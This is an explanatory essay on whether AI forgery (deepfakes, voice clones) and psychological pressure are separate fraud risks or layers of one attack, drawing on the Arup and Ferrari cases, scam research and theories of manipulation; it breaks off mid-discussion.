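# Forged Content and Psychological Exploitation in AI-Enabled Deception: Separate Hazards or Layers of One Attack

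## What do "forged content" and "exploited cognition" mean, and why are they listed as separate risks?

AI-enabled deception is the use of artificial intelligence to make people believe something untrue, usually to get money, access or information from them. Most accounts of it name two sources of danger. Forged content is material made to look as if it came from a person or place it did not, such as a cloned voice or a counterfeit website. Exploited cognition is the use of a target's fears, habits of trust or limited attention to get them to do something that careful thought would have prevented. Swindlers relied on both long before computers. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio and video, has made forgery much cheaper. It can also help with the exploitation, because a system that writes a forged letter can also keep up a patient, flattering conversation. Risk reports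 and laws often treat the two as separate problems, although many frauds contain both.

### The parts of a fraudulent phone call

Suppose a woman gets a call late one evening in what sounds like her son's voice. He says he has hit a pedestrian, the police are holding him, and his lawyer needs 6,000 dollars for bail within the hour. He asks her not to tell his father. She pays. Her son was asleep in his flat, and a fraudster had built the voice from clips the son had posted online.

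The audio is a forged artifact, which means any image, voice, video, document, website or message made to look as if it came from someone or somewhere it did not. When AI has produced the sound or picture, it is usually called a deepfake. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped guide, defines a deepfake as AI-generated audio or visual content that shows people saying or doing things they did not say or do, or events that did not occur. The two terms only partly overlap. An invoice that a clerk forges by hand is not a deepfake. A film studio that uses AI to put an actor's face on a stunt double has made a deepfake but not a forgery, because it does not present the scene as a record of real events.

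The false premise is the untrue belief the mother acts on: that her son is in custody and that money will free him. A forged artifact can produce such a belief, but so can a simple lie. If a stranger had called in his own voice and claimed to be the son's lawyer, the false premise would have been the same, without any forged audio.

The rest is pressure, which means using urgency, fear, secrecy, authority or emotional attachment to make a person act before checking. Here it consisted of the deadline, the fear, the secrecy and the claimed authority of the police. Pressure can also accompany a true premise. If the son really had been in a cell, a bail agent on commission might have hurried his mother just as hard.

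Pressure is one form of psychological exploitation, which means getting a person to act by using a bias, an emotion or a limit on attention instead of good reasons. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives a good enough answer with little effort. "It sounds like my son, so it is my son" is a heuristic, and it nearly always works for parents. A cognitive bias is a tendency to err in the same direction, often because someone applies a shortcut where it does not hold. One example is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. The cloned voice also relies on a shortcut, which makes it harder to separate forging evidence from exploiting a mind.

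Security specialists would classify the whole call as social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into handing over money, access or information, without breaking into a system. It is also an authorised payment fraud, because the mother made the payment herself. A thief who uses her stolen card details commits a different offence, and a bank needs different controls to stop him.

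### How the International AI Safety Report draws the line

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they cover deception in two sections under misuse. Section 2.1.1 covers the harm that fake content can do, especially to individuals, "other than by manipulation". Section 2.1.2 covers manipulation, including how AI-generated content changes beliefs and behaviour.

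The division between the two risks matches a difference in the evidence. Researchers know about harmful fakes largely from collections of incidents, surveys, and tests of whether people can tell a fake from the real thing. They know about influence largely from laboratory experiments, which ask people how far they agree with a statement, have them read AI-generated text or talk with a chatbot, and then ask again. In one study that Bengio and colleagues summarise, people shifted their beliefs about trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking with an AI system and by 9 points after talking with another human. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because incident counts don't measure changes in belief and these experiments don't measure how many women have had forged intimate images made of them.

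The two risks also call for different remedies and expertise. To counter fake content, Bengio and colleagues discuss detectors, warning labels, digital watermarks, signed records from cameras and microphones, and filters that stop a model from generating harmful material, which is work for engineers and forensic specialists. To counter manipulation, they discuss training models to respect a user's autonomy, monitoring outputs for manipulative passages, and educating the public, where psychologists and ethicists have more to offer. Some harms also involve only one of the two risks. Sexual images of a child do harm even when everybody knows that a machine made them, and a companion chatbot can foster emotional dependence without forging anything.

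Fraud is hard to assign to only one of the two categories. The table of harms in section 2.1.1 lists scams beside defamation, blackmail and psychological abuse, and its example is an audio clip that imitates a victim's voice to authorise a transaction. That example fits the section because such a clip may only have to pass a bank's check. But in the incidents described in the surrounding text, the fake had to persuade a person. Executives authorised transfers of millions, and ordinary people sent smaller sums to impostors posing as a loved one. Section 2.1.2 also begins its account of deliberate manipulation with criminals who use AI-generated content to get people to send money or sensitive information, so the bail call fits both sections.

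An illustration of manipulation in section 2.1.2 shows how the two risks overlap. It is a phishing email (a message that tricks people into revealing sensitive data) that an AI system wrote from a profile of its target. The sender signs as a research coordinator, praises the target's recent paper, offers a place in a project and gives an application deadline. The email is counterfeit, relies on a false premise and applies some mild pressure.

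The definitions leave the two categories overlapping. Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal, and manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour without that person's "full awareness or understanding". The mother in the bail call plainly lacks full understanding. Read literally, the definition of manipulation covers every forgery that moves a victim to act, so most of the scams in section 2.1.1 would belong in the section on manipulation. The two sections do refer to each other, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. They also warn that their categories are not mutually exclusive, but that warning is about misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, not the two sections within misuse.

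The division between risks has also changed since the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which covered harm to individuals through fake content in one section and the manipulation of public opinion in the next. The first section included both scams and the use of fakes to manipulate an individual psychologically, so the bail call clearly belonged there. The older division was based on who suffers, while the newer one is based on how the harm comes about.

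In *The AI risk repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from existing documents and sorted most of them into a common scheme. One category, "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", covers both impersonating a trusted person for money and manipulating beliefs or behaviour. The risks in it share a motive, personal advantage over others, and the category is broad enough to include plagiarism and humiliating sexual imagery. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, both use this category. One of those experts also grouped the two risks together, expecting chief executives, researchers and ministers to "regularly fall for scams and manipulations".

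Putting both risks under one heading does not ensure that people describe them as one attack, however. *Unmitigated?* reproduces a passage in which the National Bank of Canada names synthetic identities, deepfake impersonation, automated phishing and fraud sold as a service. These examples cover forgery and automation, but the bank does not mention what the impostor says to make a customer hurry.

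In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had a language model build a scheme of harms from 575,000 Reddit posts without using an existing classification. The scheme put scams that use voice clones and deepfakes under financial harm, deepfake abuse under misleading content, and automated phishing scripts under cybersecurity, though its definition of deepfake abuse also includes "fraudulent impersonations". Two of the researchers checked the model's labels on a sample of posts and agreed with each other about 72% of the time before conferring. They attributed the disagreements partly to ambiguous posts and partly to the fluid boundaries between harms. Reddit users are not a cross-section of victims, and a language model's groupings are weak evidence about the world. Still, if forged content and exploitation formed two plainly separate clusters in people's complaints,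 this method might have found them, but the model grouped fraud by the kind of loss instead.

### Whether a deepfake has to deceive

Forged content and exploited cognition are hard to separate partly because of how forged content is defined. A definition can depend on what the content depicts, how it seems to a viewer, or what its maker intended, and each of these includes the victim's psychology to a different degree.

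Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, a video is a deepfake if it shows something that did not happen, regardless of anyone's intent. The definition in the European Union's AI Act also depends on what a viewer would believe. Zolynski (2026) reports in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* that the Act's term covers AI-generated or altered images, audio and video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and that a person would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The maker's purpose is not part of this definition, but legislators have attached a duty of disclosure to content that meets it.

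Academic writers mostly define deepfakes by their purpose. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) collected 826 peer-reviewed papers and found an explicit or implied definition in 659 of them. It coded 624 of those (94.7%) as treating deepfakes as deceptive and 110 (16.7%) as allowing for honest uses such as teaching, research or entertainment. Some papers fell into both groups, and only about 5% dealt with honest uses alone. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* likewise defined AI-generated fake content as differing from reality "in a malicious or deceptive way", but the second edition's definition of a deepfake omits that qualification.

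The 94.7% probably overstates how many authors wrote deception into the definition itself. Liu and colleagues used a language model to extract and code the definitions, some of which it had to infer, and they counted the uses a paper discussed as well as its wording. One entry defines deepfakes only as realistic-looking face images generated by AI, yet it is coded as deceptive. They also covered only papers in English. Even with these doubts, the tendency to define deepfakes as deceptive is strong. If a deepfake is by definition meant to deceive people, then an effect on somebody's mind is already part of the hazard called "fake content", and a second heading for effects on minds in a list of risks will overlap with it.

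### Two views and what they predict

On the two-hazards view, forged content and psychological exploitation are distinct risks that need distinct responses. Its supporters can point out that forgery gives a person false evidence, while exploitation interferes with how she uses the evidence she has. Even a perfectly careful reasoner could fall for a good enough forgery, and someone with perfectly accurate information could still panic. Finding both in one fraud is weak evidence that they are a single hazard, since separate hazards can occur together, as when an earthquake causes a fire.

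The layers view holds that forged content and exploited cognition are usually parts of one attack, in which the forgery delivers the psychological pressure. A fraudster who fakes a son's voice wants the mother to transfer money, and he chose that voice because no other would frighten her as much. Supporters of this view argue that assessing the audio without the fear leaves out half of the attack. They can hold this about fraud and still accept that forged intimate images and dependence on chatbots are separate harms.

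No formal school defends either view. Listing the two risks separately in a table of contents, as Bengio and colleagues do, suggests the two-hazards view, and merging them into one category suggests the layers view, but neither choice is an argument. Both views can be tested because they lead to different predictions.

If the hazards are distinct, many real cases should involve only forgery and many only psychological pressure, and in cases with both, the forgery should have no particular relation to the pressure. If they are layers of one attack, most frauds should contain both, and the forgery should suit the response the fraudster needs, such as a child's voice to cause fear or a chief executive's face to get obedience.

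Experiments could distinguish the two views more clearly. Suppose four groups receive a fraudulent request, with or without a convincing fake and with or without pressure. 5% comply when the request has neither, 15% when it has only the fake, and 15% when it has only the pressure. If the fake and the pressure work independently, so that their effects add up, about 25% should comply when the request has both. If the fake serves to deliver the pressure, the share should be well above 25%, perhaps 50%. A share below 25% would be evidence against both views, since it would suggest that the fake and the pressure are substitutes, and that a frightened enough victim barely needs to see a forgery to comply. The studies of detection and persuasion that Bengio and colleagues summarise mostly measure only one of the two factors, so they don't allow this comparison.

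The two views lead to different defences. If forged content and manipulation are separate hazards, tools aimed at content should reduce the harm from forgeries whatever happens to manipulation, which would need its own programme. The leading content tool is provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. Supporters of the layers view expect less from provenance, because a fraudster who can no longer use a clone of a son's voice may ring his mother as his lawyer and tell the same story. They put more hope in independent verification, which means checking a request through a channel the requester does not control, such as the son's own number in his mother's phone. That check works against both cloned voices and plain lies. But if the forgery delivers the pressure, as the layers view holds, removing it should cripple the attack, and that is hard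 to square with fraudsters being able to switch easily to a plain lie, which would suggest the forgery added little.

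## How do fabrication and psychological pressure work together in a fraud?

The bail call was fictional, but Hong Kong police have described a real fraud in enough detail to trace how forgery and pressure were used from the first email to the last payment. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraudsters after a video meeting in which he was the only real participant. The case is not typical. Police publicised it because it was the first of its kind in the city and the sum was large, Kong reported in *Everyone looked real*.

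### The Hong Kong case, step by step

In mid-January the employee, who worked in the finance department, got an email that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and called for a secret transaction. The forged email applied pressure through secrecy and the supposed sender's rank. The talk of a secret transaction made the employee suspect phishing, according to Chen and Magramo in *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*. A demand for secrecy is a warning sign when the sender's identity is in doubt, so at this stage the pressure worked against the fraudsters and nearly ended the fraud.

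They also invited him to a group video conference, where he saw people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues he knew, and he put his doubts aside. The fakes supplied evidence of identity that the email lacked. They probably also made the demand for secrecy seem less odd, because the employee now believed it came from the real chief financial officer, whose job ordinarily includes confidential deals.

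The fabricated colleagues made the request look like something the firm had already settled, which a fabricated boss could not have done alone. Kong notes that in earlier cases fraudsters had tricked their victims in one-to-one video calls, where a victim has only the impostor's word that a request is normal. When several colleagues hear a request and nobody objects, a sensible employee takes that as some evidence that the firm has agreed to it.

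Police said that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance, using video and audio of the executives that they found online, and that it involved no dialogue with the employee, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). A question that needed an answer could therefore have exposed the fraud. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the police cybercrime bureau, explained why victims tend not to ask one. He said that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally may not interrupt them, and that the fraudsters claim to be very busy and leave straight after giving their orders.

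Chan was describing a common method and did not claim to know what this employee was thinking. But the employee recalled that the "chief financial officer" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. Tech Monitor reported a simpler explanation from Baron Chan, another officer in the same bureau, who said the employee paid because the people on the screen looked like the real people. The two explanations are compatible. The employee believed he was meeting his colleagues because of the likeness, and the rank and the hurry kept him from doing anything that would have exposed the fraud.

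After the meeting, the fraudsters sent payment orders by instant message, according to *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Hong Kong government to the city's legislature in June 2024. The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. According to The Standard, the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff to seem more credible, and told other employees to attend the meeting too.

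The mother in the bail call had an hour, but this employee had a week, with several nights to think. Hurry can explain why he asked nothing during the meeting, but it explains much less about the days that followed, because panic is hard to sustain that long. Secrecy is a likelier explanation, since it would have made asking a colleague an ordinary question feel like disobeying orders. Habit may also have contributed, as each completed transfer would have made the next look more routine. Both explanations are guesses, because the published accounts don't give the employee's reasons.

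The fraud came to light when he checked with head office, which China Daily (2024) reports was only days after the transfers. Police received a report on 29 January. The money had gone by then, but one conversation outside the fraudsters' control was enough to expose the false premise.

Much about the case is still not public. Arup confirmed months later that it was the victim, but declined to give details during the investigation, which was still open in June 2024. Police announced six arrests at their February briefing, but Chen and Magramo describe these only as connected with "such scams". Police told AFP, in a report carried by Hong Kong Free Press, that they had arrested nobody in this case. The accounts leave out who else at Arup had to approve the transfers and why the employee contacted head office when he did.

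They also do not show how good the fakes were. The evidence that the fakes removed the victim's doubts is his own account, as retold by police, and a man who has just sent away HK$200 million may well remember them as flawless. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. It took him about 45 minutes and was not particularly convincing, he said in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). He called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and stressed that nobody had compromised the firm's systems. His description fits the layers view because it puts the deception of people first and the technology second, but as the person in charge of those systems, he also has an interest in saying that they did not fail.

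The Hong Kong government describes a case from May 2024 that used the same method as the Arup fraud. A fraudster contacted an employee of a multinational trading company on WhatsApp, again posing as a chief financial officer in Britain. A video conference of nearly 30 minutes followed, in which police believe he played altered public footage, and he told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million. This case and Arup's were two of only three deepfake fraud cases that Hong Kong police recorded from the start of 2023 to the end of May 2024, so they are weak evidence of how most frauds work.

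### An impersonation that failed

In July 2024, somebody tried a similar approach on Ferrari. *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024) draws on messages seen by Bloomberg and on unnamed sources. Ferrari declined to comment. An executive received WhatsApp messages about a big acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The sender asked the executive to be ready to sign a nondisclosure agreement, claimed that the market regulator and the stock exchange already knew of the deal, and called for discretion. In a phone call that followed, the caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well and asked for help with a currency transaction.

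The forgery had visible flaws, because neither the phone number nor the profile picture was Vigna's usual one. The caller said the matter was so confidential that he had to use a different phone. This appeal to secrecy compensated for a weakness in the forgery, much as hurry had in Hong Kong.

The executive grew suspicious and began to notice a slightly mechanical intonation. When the executive apologised, explained the need to identify the caller, and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days before, the caller hung up.

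MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* credits this simple test with preventing what could have been a major loss. That may overstate the question's role, since the executive was already suspicious and might have refused to pay or checked in some other way. But the question did settle the matter within seconds, and a better voice clone would not have helped the caller answer it, because the answer depended on knowing what Vigna had said in a private conversation that week.

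The same question would have defeated the recorded meeting in Hong Kong. In that sense the successful fraud used the weaker forgery, since the Ferrari caller could respond to what he heard. But the Ferrari executive faced a single voice on the phone and knew Vigna well enough to get book recommendations from him. The Arup employee faced what looked like his finance chief and a group of colleagues, in a meeting that gave him no chance to speak. Two cases cannot show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that a forgery only has to withstand the tests the victim feels free to apply.

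### The weaknesses that fraudsters use

Fraud researchers described this reluctance to question a superior well before deepfakes existed. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) draws on *The Real Hustle*, a BBC television series whose presenters carried out hundreds of known scams on unsuspecting people, filmed them with hidden cameras and then returned the money. Stajano is a computer security researcher, and Wilson is a conjuror who co-wrote the series. They drew seven principles from the scams, each describing an ordinary human tendency that swindlers exploit.

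Two of the seven principles fit the Hong Kong meeting closely. The social compliance principle is that society trains people not to question authority. The herd principle is that even suspicious people relax when everyone around them seems to be taking the same risk. Stajano and Wilson illustrate the herd principle with three-card Monte, a street game in which a player bets on which of three cards is the winner. They consider the operator's sleight of hand the least important part of the trick, though most people assume it is central. The游戏 makes money because accomplices posing as players and onlookers bet so eagerly that a passer-by wants to join in. At Arup, the fabricated colleagues served as that crowd, so the fraudsters didn't have to hire accomplices.

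The Monte depends on fakery as well as manipulation. The accomplices in the crowd are real people, but their enthusiasm persuades passers-by only because they mistake the accomplices for strangers with their own money at stake.

Each of the seven principles can be tested the same way, by asking whether it would still work on someone who had been told nothing untrue. Stajano and Wilson don't sort their principles this way, but their examples make it possible.

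| Principle, and the tendency behind it | How it works without a lie | What a fraudster usually has to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction: people miss what they are not attending to | A pickpocket jostles someone in a crowd | Often nothing |
| Social compliance: people obey authority | A real boss orders a foolish payment | Rank or office |
| Herd: people follow others | Investors copy each other into a bubble | Independent bystanders |
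| Dishonesty: people hide their own wrongdoing | A guilty person avoids the police | The offer that tempted them |
| Kindness: people like to help | A charity describes a real disaster | A person in need |
| Need and greed: people chase what they badly want | A shop sells a real product | The prize |
| Time: people reason less under a deadline | A sale really does end tonight | The deadline |

All seven principles can influence people without a false premise, but a fraudster needs one to profit from most of them, because he has no rank, no crowd of satisfied investors and no prize to hand over. The main exceptions are distraction, which may involve no claim at all, and the later stage of the dishonesty principle. Someone who has agreed to help move a supposed official's stolen millions has a real reason to avoid the police, even though the millions never existed.

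Research on honest selling supports the same conclusion. The psychologist Robert Cialdini worked undercover to study how salespeople persuade, and Stajano and Wilson found his principles of influence "remarkably similar" to those of fraudsters. His authority principle matches their social compliance principle, and his social proof matches their herd principle. His scarcity principle, that people want something more when it seems about to run out, is close to their time principle. He also lists reciprocation, the urge to return a favour, and commitment, the pull to stay consistent with what one has already done. A free sample followed by a sales pitch relies on reciprocation without any falsehood. Because the same techniques can sell real goods, it is mainly the false premise that makes a fraud.

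Stajano and Wilson's evidence comes from a television series, which they acknowledge is not a controlled experiment. It cannot show how much each principle contributed to a scam, and principles this broad are easy to find in any fraud after the fact. Stajano and Wilson care less about the exact list than about the idea that a small set of patterns recurs.

A more systematic study, *The psychology of scams* (2009), examined mass-marketed scams such as bogus lotteries and miracle cures. The psychologists Lea, Fischer and Evans at the University of Exeter wrote it for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer protection agency. They interviewed victims, analysed the wording of a large collection of scam letters and emails, gave questionnaires to the public, and posted a simulated prize-draw scam to see who would respond. Two kinds of appeal stood out. Scammers appealed to trust and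 authority through signs that an offer came from a reliable institution. They also used visceral triggers, which are basic desires and fears that make people less inclined to examine a message closely. Appeals to trust and authority tend to need a forged artifact, such as an official-looking letter, while visceral triggers can work through a promise or threat alone. Most scams used both, which gives some support to the layers view from before generative AI. However, this finding concerns what scammers put in their letters, and does not show that the combination worked better than either part.

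Scam victims reported putting more mental effort into analysing scam offers than non-victims did, and they often knew more than average about the subject, such as lotteries or investments. These findings complicate the picture of a victim who is too rushed to think. Lea and his colleagues suggest that the difference in effort arises partly because many non-victims throw scam letters away without a second glance. But careful thought is a poor defence if it starts from a false premise, as when someone spends an evening working out how to invest winnings that do not exist.

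Other victims saw that something was wrong with the offer but treated it as a long-odds gamble, because the prize was so large compared with the small sum they had to send. Some chose to hide their decision from family and friends, almost as if they feared that someone would confirm their doubts. In Hong Kong, the fraudsters had to demand this secrecy.

This suggests that how convincing a forgery must be depends on the weakness it exploits. A hopeful gambler may send money in response to a shabby letter, since a small chance of a fortune is enough for him. The Arup employee had no reported prize to gain and risked a great deal if the request was false, so he needed to be nearly certain that it was real. That would explain why the email failed and the video meeting succeeded, although no experiment in these sources tests this explanation.

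### The attack as a sequence of stages

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) proposes an eight-stage model of frauds that use generative AI. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who runs a digital marketing agency and chairs the Pakistani chapter of an AI association. In the first three stages, the attacker collects public information about the target, profiles how the person to be impersonated communicates, and produces the fake voice or video. In the fourth, the attacker arranges the channels, for example an email followed by a video meeting and then private messages. In the fifth, the attacker uses psychological triggers such as authority, urgency and secrecy. In the sixth, which Ashraf calls decision compression, the attacker reduces the victim's opportunity to verify the request. In the seventh the victim complies, and in the eighth the attacker hides the proceeds or comes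 back for more.

In the model, forgery and pressure are layers of one attack, with forgery dominating the early stages and pressure the later ones. Ashraf argues that the real target is the victim's decision, so defenders are wrong to concentrate on spotting fake media. He presents decision compression as new. It includes deadlines, but also anything that keeps the victim from reaching an independent source, such as an order to tell nobody or a channel that the attacker already occupies.

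Ashraf has so far applied the model only to the Hong Kong case, and the fit is uneven. He codes the time between first contact and compliance as "compressed", which his scheme defines as 5 to 30 minutes, but adds "same-day", a separate category of up to 24 hours. The South China Morning Post reports that the transfers ran over a week. Nobody has published the time between the first email and the first transfer, but most of the money may well have left after the first day. For most of that week, the fraudsters restricted whom the employee felt able to consult more than they restricted his time. Ashraf's definition allows for this, but his time scale doesn't capture it.

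He also states that all five of his categories of "trust cue" were present in the case. One of them is provenance, which covers fake or ambiguous signs that content is authentic. The police statements don't mention any such signs, but they do support two other categories, the imitation of faces and voices and the apparent agreement of colleagues.

Ashraf proposes four hypotheses but has tested none of them. He expects victims to have less time to decide when a fraud moves between more channels. He also expects AI to raise compliance in scams that build trust over days, as one romance-baiting experiment suggests. As more firms adopt call-back checks, he expects fraudsters to intercept them, and as provenance signals spread, he expects fraudsters to counterfeit them. He acknowledges that his public sources over-represent spectacular losses and that nobody has checked whether two people would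 code the same incident the same way.

A larger set of coded cases would help with those questions but could not settle whether forgery and pressure are layers of one attack. Ashraf defines a synthetic trust attack as one that uses both AI-generated cues and psychological triggers, and under his coding rules, an incident counts only if it shows at least one trigger. Every fraud in such a dataset would therefore contain pressure.

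## Is there a principled way to tell a false premise from an exploited weakness?

To count how many frauds depend on pressure, researchers need a way to tell whether a victim acted on a false premise, gave in to a weakness, or did both. Philosophers working on the closely related question of what makes an influence manipulative disagree about whether lying to someone and playing on her emotions are the same kind of act.

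### What counts as manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) introduces the problem with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to do something she would rather not do. He might exaggerate its advantages, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, undermine her trust in her own judgement, or fix her attention on something she fears. People commonly call all of these manipulation, but only some involve a falsehood, so it is hard to say what they have in common.

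One suggestion is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people imagine them, where the target does not deliberate at all. Neither a lie nor a frightening story works like that. The mother in the bail call reasons that her son is in trouble, that money would help, and that she has the money. A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. Deception and emotional exploitation then differ in kind, because a lie gives the victim an apparent reason to act, whereas fear can move her without one. But this version covers too much. Graphic warnings about smoking work partly through fear, and an applicant who dresses up for an interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes can't justify, yet few people would call either manipulative.

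In a newer version, Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's ability to act on reasons to make them respond badly to the reasons they have. Lies and guilt trips both do this, so his theory puts them in the same category. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to theories of this type because "reasons" can mean several things. This ambiguity matters in the bail call, where the mother had no reason to pay if her reasons are the facts, but responded to her reasons quite well if they are what she believed.

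In a second group of theories, manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and could not easily become aware of. The International AI Safety Report's definition similarly depends on whether people are fully aware of the influence. Forgeries and concealed appeals to a bias both fit this account, so it puts them in the same category. Open pressure, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone, does not fit because nothing is hidden. The bail call fits only partly, since the mother knows she has a deadline but not that a fraudster invented it.

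It is also unclear what has to stay hidden for a message to count as manipulative. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or how the message was produced. If it is how the message was produced, any AI-generated message, even an accurate weather forecast, would be manipulative unless someone disclosed its origin.

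Robert Noggle's trickery account, proposed in 1996, unites the two more neatly. Noggle holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it rests on something less relevant to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make her mental states fall short in one of these ways. Deception is manipulation aimed at a belief, and emotional exploitation is the same kind of act aimed at a different state.

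This favours the layers view, mainly because one faulty state depends on the other. The mother's terror is faulty only because she falsely believes her son has been arrested, when the fraudster knows he is safe at home. If he really had been arrested, she would be right to be alarmed. Once she learns the truth, she has no reason to be afraid. Both acts also come under one heading, but that matters less, since acts in the same category can need different defences. Theft and arson are both crimes, for example, but a good lock does little against arson.

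Pressure accounts support the opposite conclusion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor would be upset if he refused, although he isn't convinced he needs it. They place such cases between rational persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies the most. A lie doesn't fit naturally on this scale because it need not attach any bad consequence to refusing, so on these accounts deception and pressure are different in kind. But most of the philosophers in this group claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

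Several philosophers include both trickery and pressure in their accounts of manipulation. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, which is very close to the pair of hazards in modern risk reports. His definition treats these as two kinds of manipulation but does not explain why one word covers both. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is a hybrid of deception and coercion. That describes many frauds well, but it does not easily cover pure cases, such as peer pressure without any lies.

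In 2025 Noggle tried to unify pressure and trickery by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. In his view, manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone just to end the nagging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this claim will prove convincing. Oddly, it would make the bail call entirely trickery, despite the deadline, because the mother thinks paying is right and so isn't acting against her judgement. An employee who suspects a fraud but pays because he cannot face contradicting his boss would be a victim of pressure.

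Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. In a 2025 book he argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary around them. If he is right, it makes more sense to look for particular features of a fraud than to ask whether it counts as manipulation. Anne Barnhill recommends a similar approach for much of applied ethics.

### Manipulation without faulty reasoning

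The trickery account has faced two main lines of criticism. Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that many manipulators don't aim to produce a faulty mental state. In one of his examples, a husband who cooks badly tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. In another, a politician makes sexist comments to anger his opponents, because their anger helps him with his own supporters. He uses their anger even though it is a perfectly reasonable response to sexism.

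Klenk considers adding standards for the manipulator's own conduct to the theory, but thinks this would turn it into a loose collection of different rules. He proposes instead that manipulation is negligent influence, in which the manipulator does not choose a method for its potential to reveal reasons to the target. On his account, lies and emotional blackmail again belong to one kind, united by the manipulator's attitude. The account is therefore of little use for sorting the parts of a fraud, because a fraudster is equally careless of his victim's reasons when he forges a voice and when he invents a deadline.

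The example of the politician is more useful, because fraudsters also exploit reactions that are working properly, such as a mother's alarm at her child's arrest. But the politician's opponents are angry about something he really said, while the mother is alarmed by an arrest that never happened.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, goes further and argues that manipulation can depend on the target reasoning well. He gives counterexamples to increasingly broad readings of the claim that manipulators bypass or subvert reason. A sceptical candidate who quotes Scripture to religious voters isn't bypassing their reasoning, because he needs them to infer that he is like them. A doctor who says that 10% of patients do not survive a treatment, without adding that 90% do, exploits a bias the patient already has and need not stir up any disabling emotion. A man who hopes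 to inherit from his cousin can lead the cousin to suicide with powerful arguments against God's existence, if the cousin already believes that life without God is not worth living.

Gorin adds cases in which the target has only good reasons, because a critic could reply that the cousin was acting on a bad reason all along. In one, a man plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving sensible advice, making true claims that are easy to check, and criticising other liars. He never tells the lie because he has to leave the country before the two months are up. His friend had good grounds to trust him, but could fairly complain of manipulation after finding the plan in the man's journal.

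The operator of a fake investment site could do the same by paying out a customer's first few withdrawals on time. Prompt repayment is real evidence that a firm is sound, and a careful customer would take it into account. Gorin's example shows that manipulation can work without exploiting a weakness. It leaves open whether manipulation can work without a false premise, because the friend wrongly assumes that the advice is sincere.

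### Google DeepMind's definitions

AI researchers have adopted some of these ideas. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) offer definitions for developers who want to reduce harmful persuasion. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and their paper mainly concerns text-generating AI. They call AI output manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do so by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information". And it must be likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

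The "or" in the second condition makes misrepresentation a separate way to manipulate someone, as in Rudinow's definition. But El-Sayed and colleagues also call deception a special case of manipulation, and in a diagram they describe manipulation as persuasion that exploits biases and heuristics, "including deception". That would make every deception an exploitation of bias. Yet their list of persuasive mechanisms separates the two, with "deception and lack of transparency" in one entry and "manipulative strategies" in another. The cloned voice in the bail call belongs in the first entry, which covers deepfakes of a person's voice or face, and the mother's fear belongs in the second, which includes fearmongering. Both entries are among the mechanisms with the highest risk of harm.

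The two entries also overlap. El-Sayed and colleagues define fearmongering to include inventing dangers as well as exaggerating them. They also list promises of reward as a manipulative strategy, and note that these are deceptive only if they are broken.

El-Sayed and colleagues justify ranking deception highly by claiming that deception and lack of transparency "always circumvent a person's rational decision-making capabilities". If that were true, a false premise would always involve an exploited weakness, or something close to one, and there would be little point in telling them apart.

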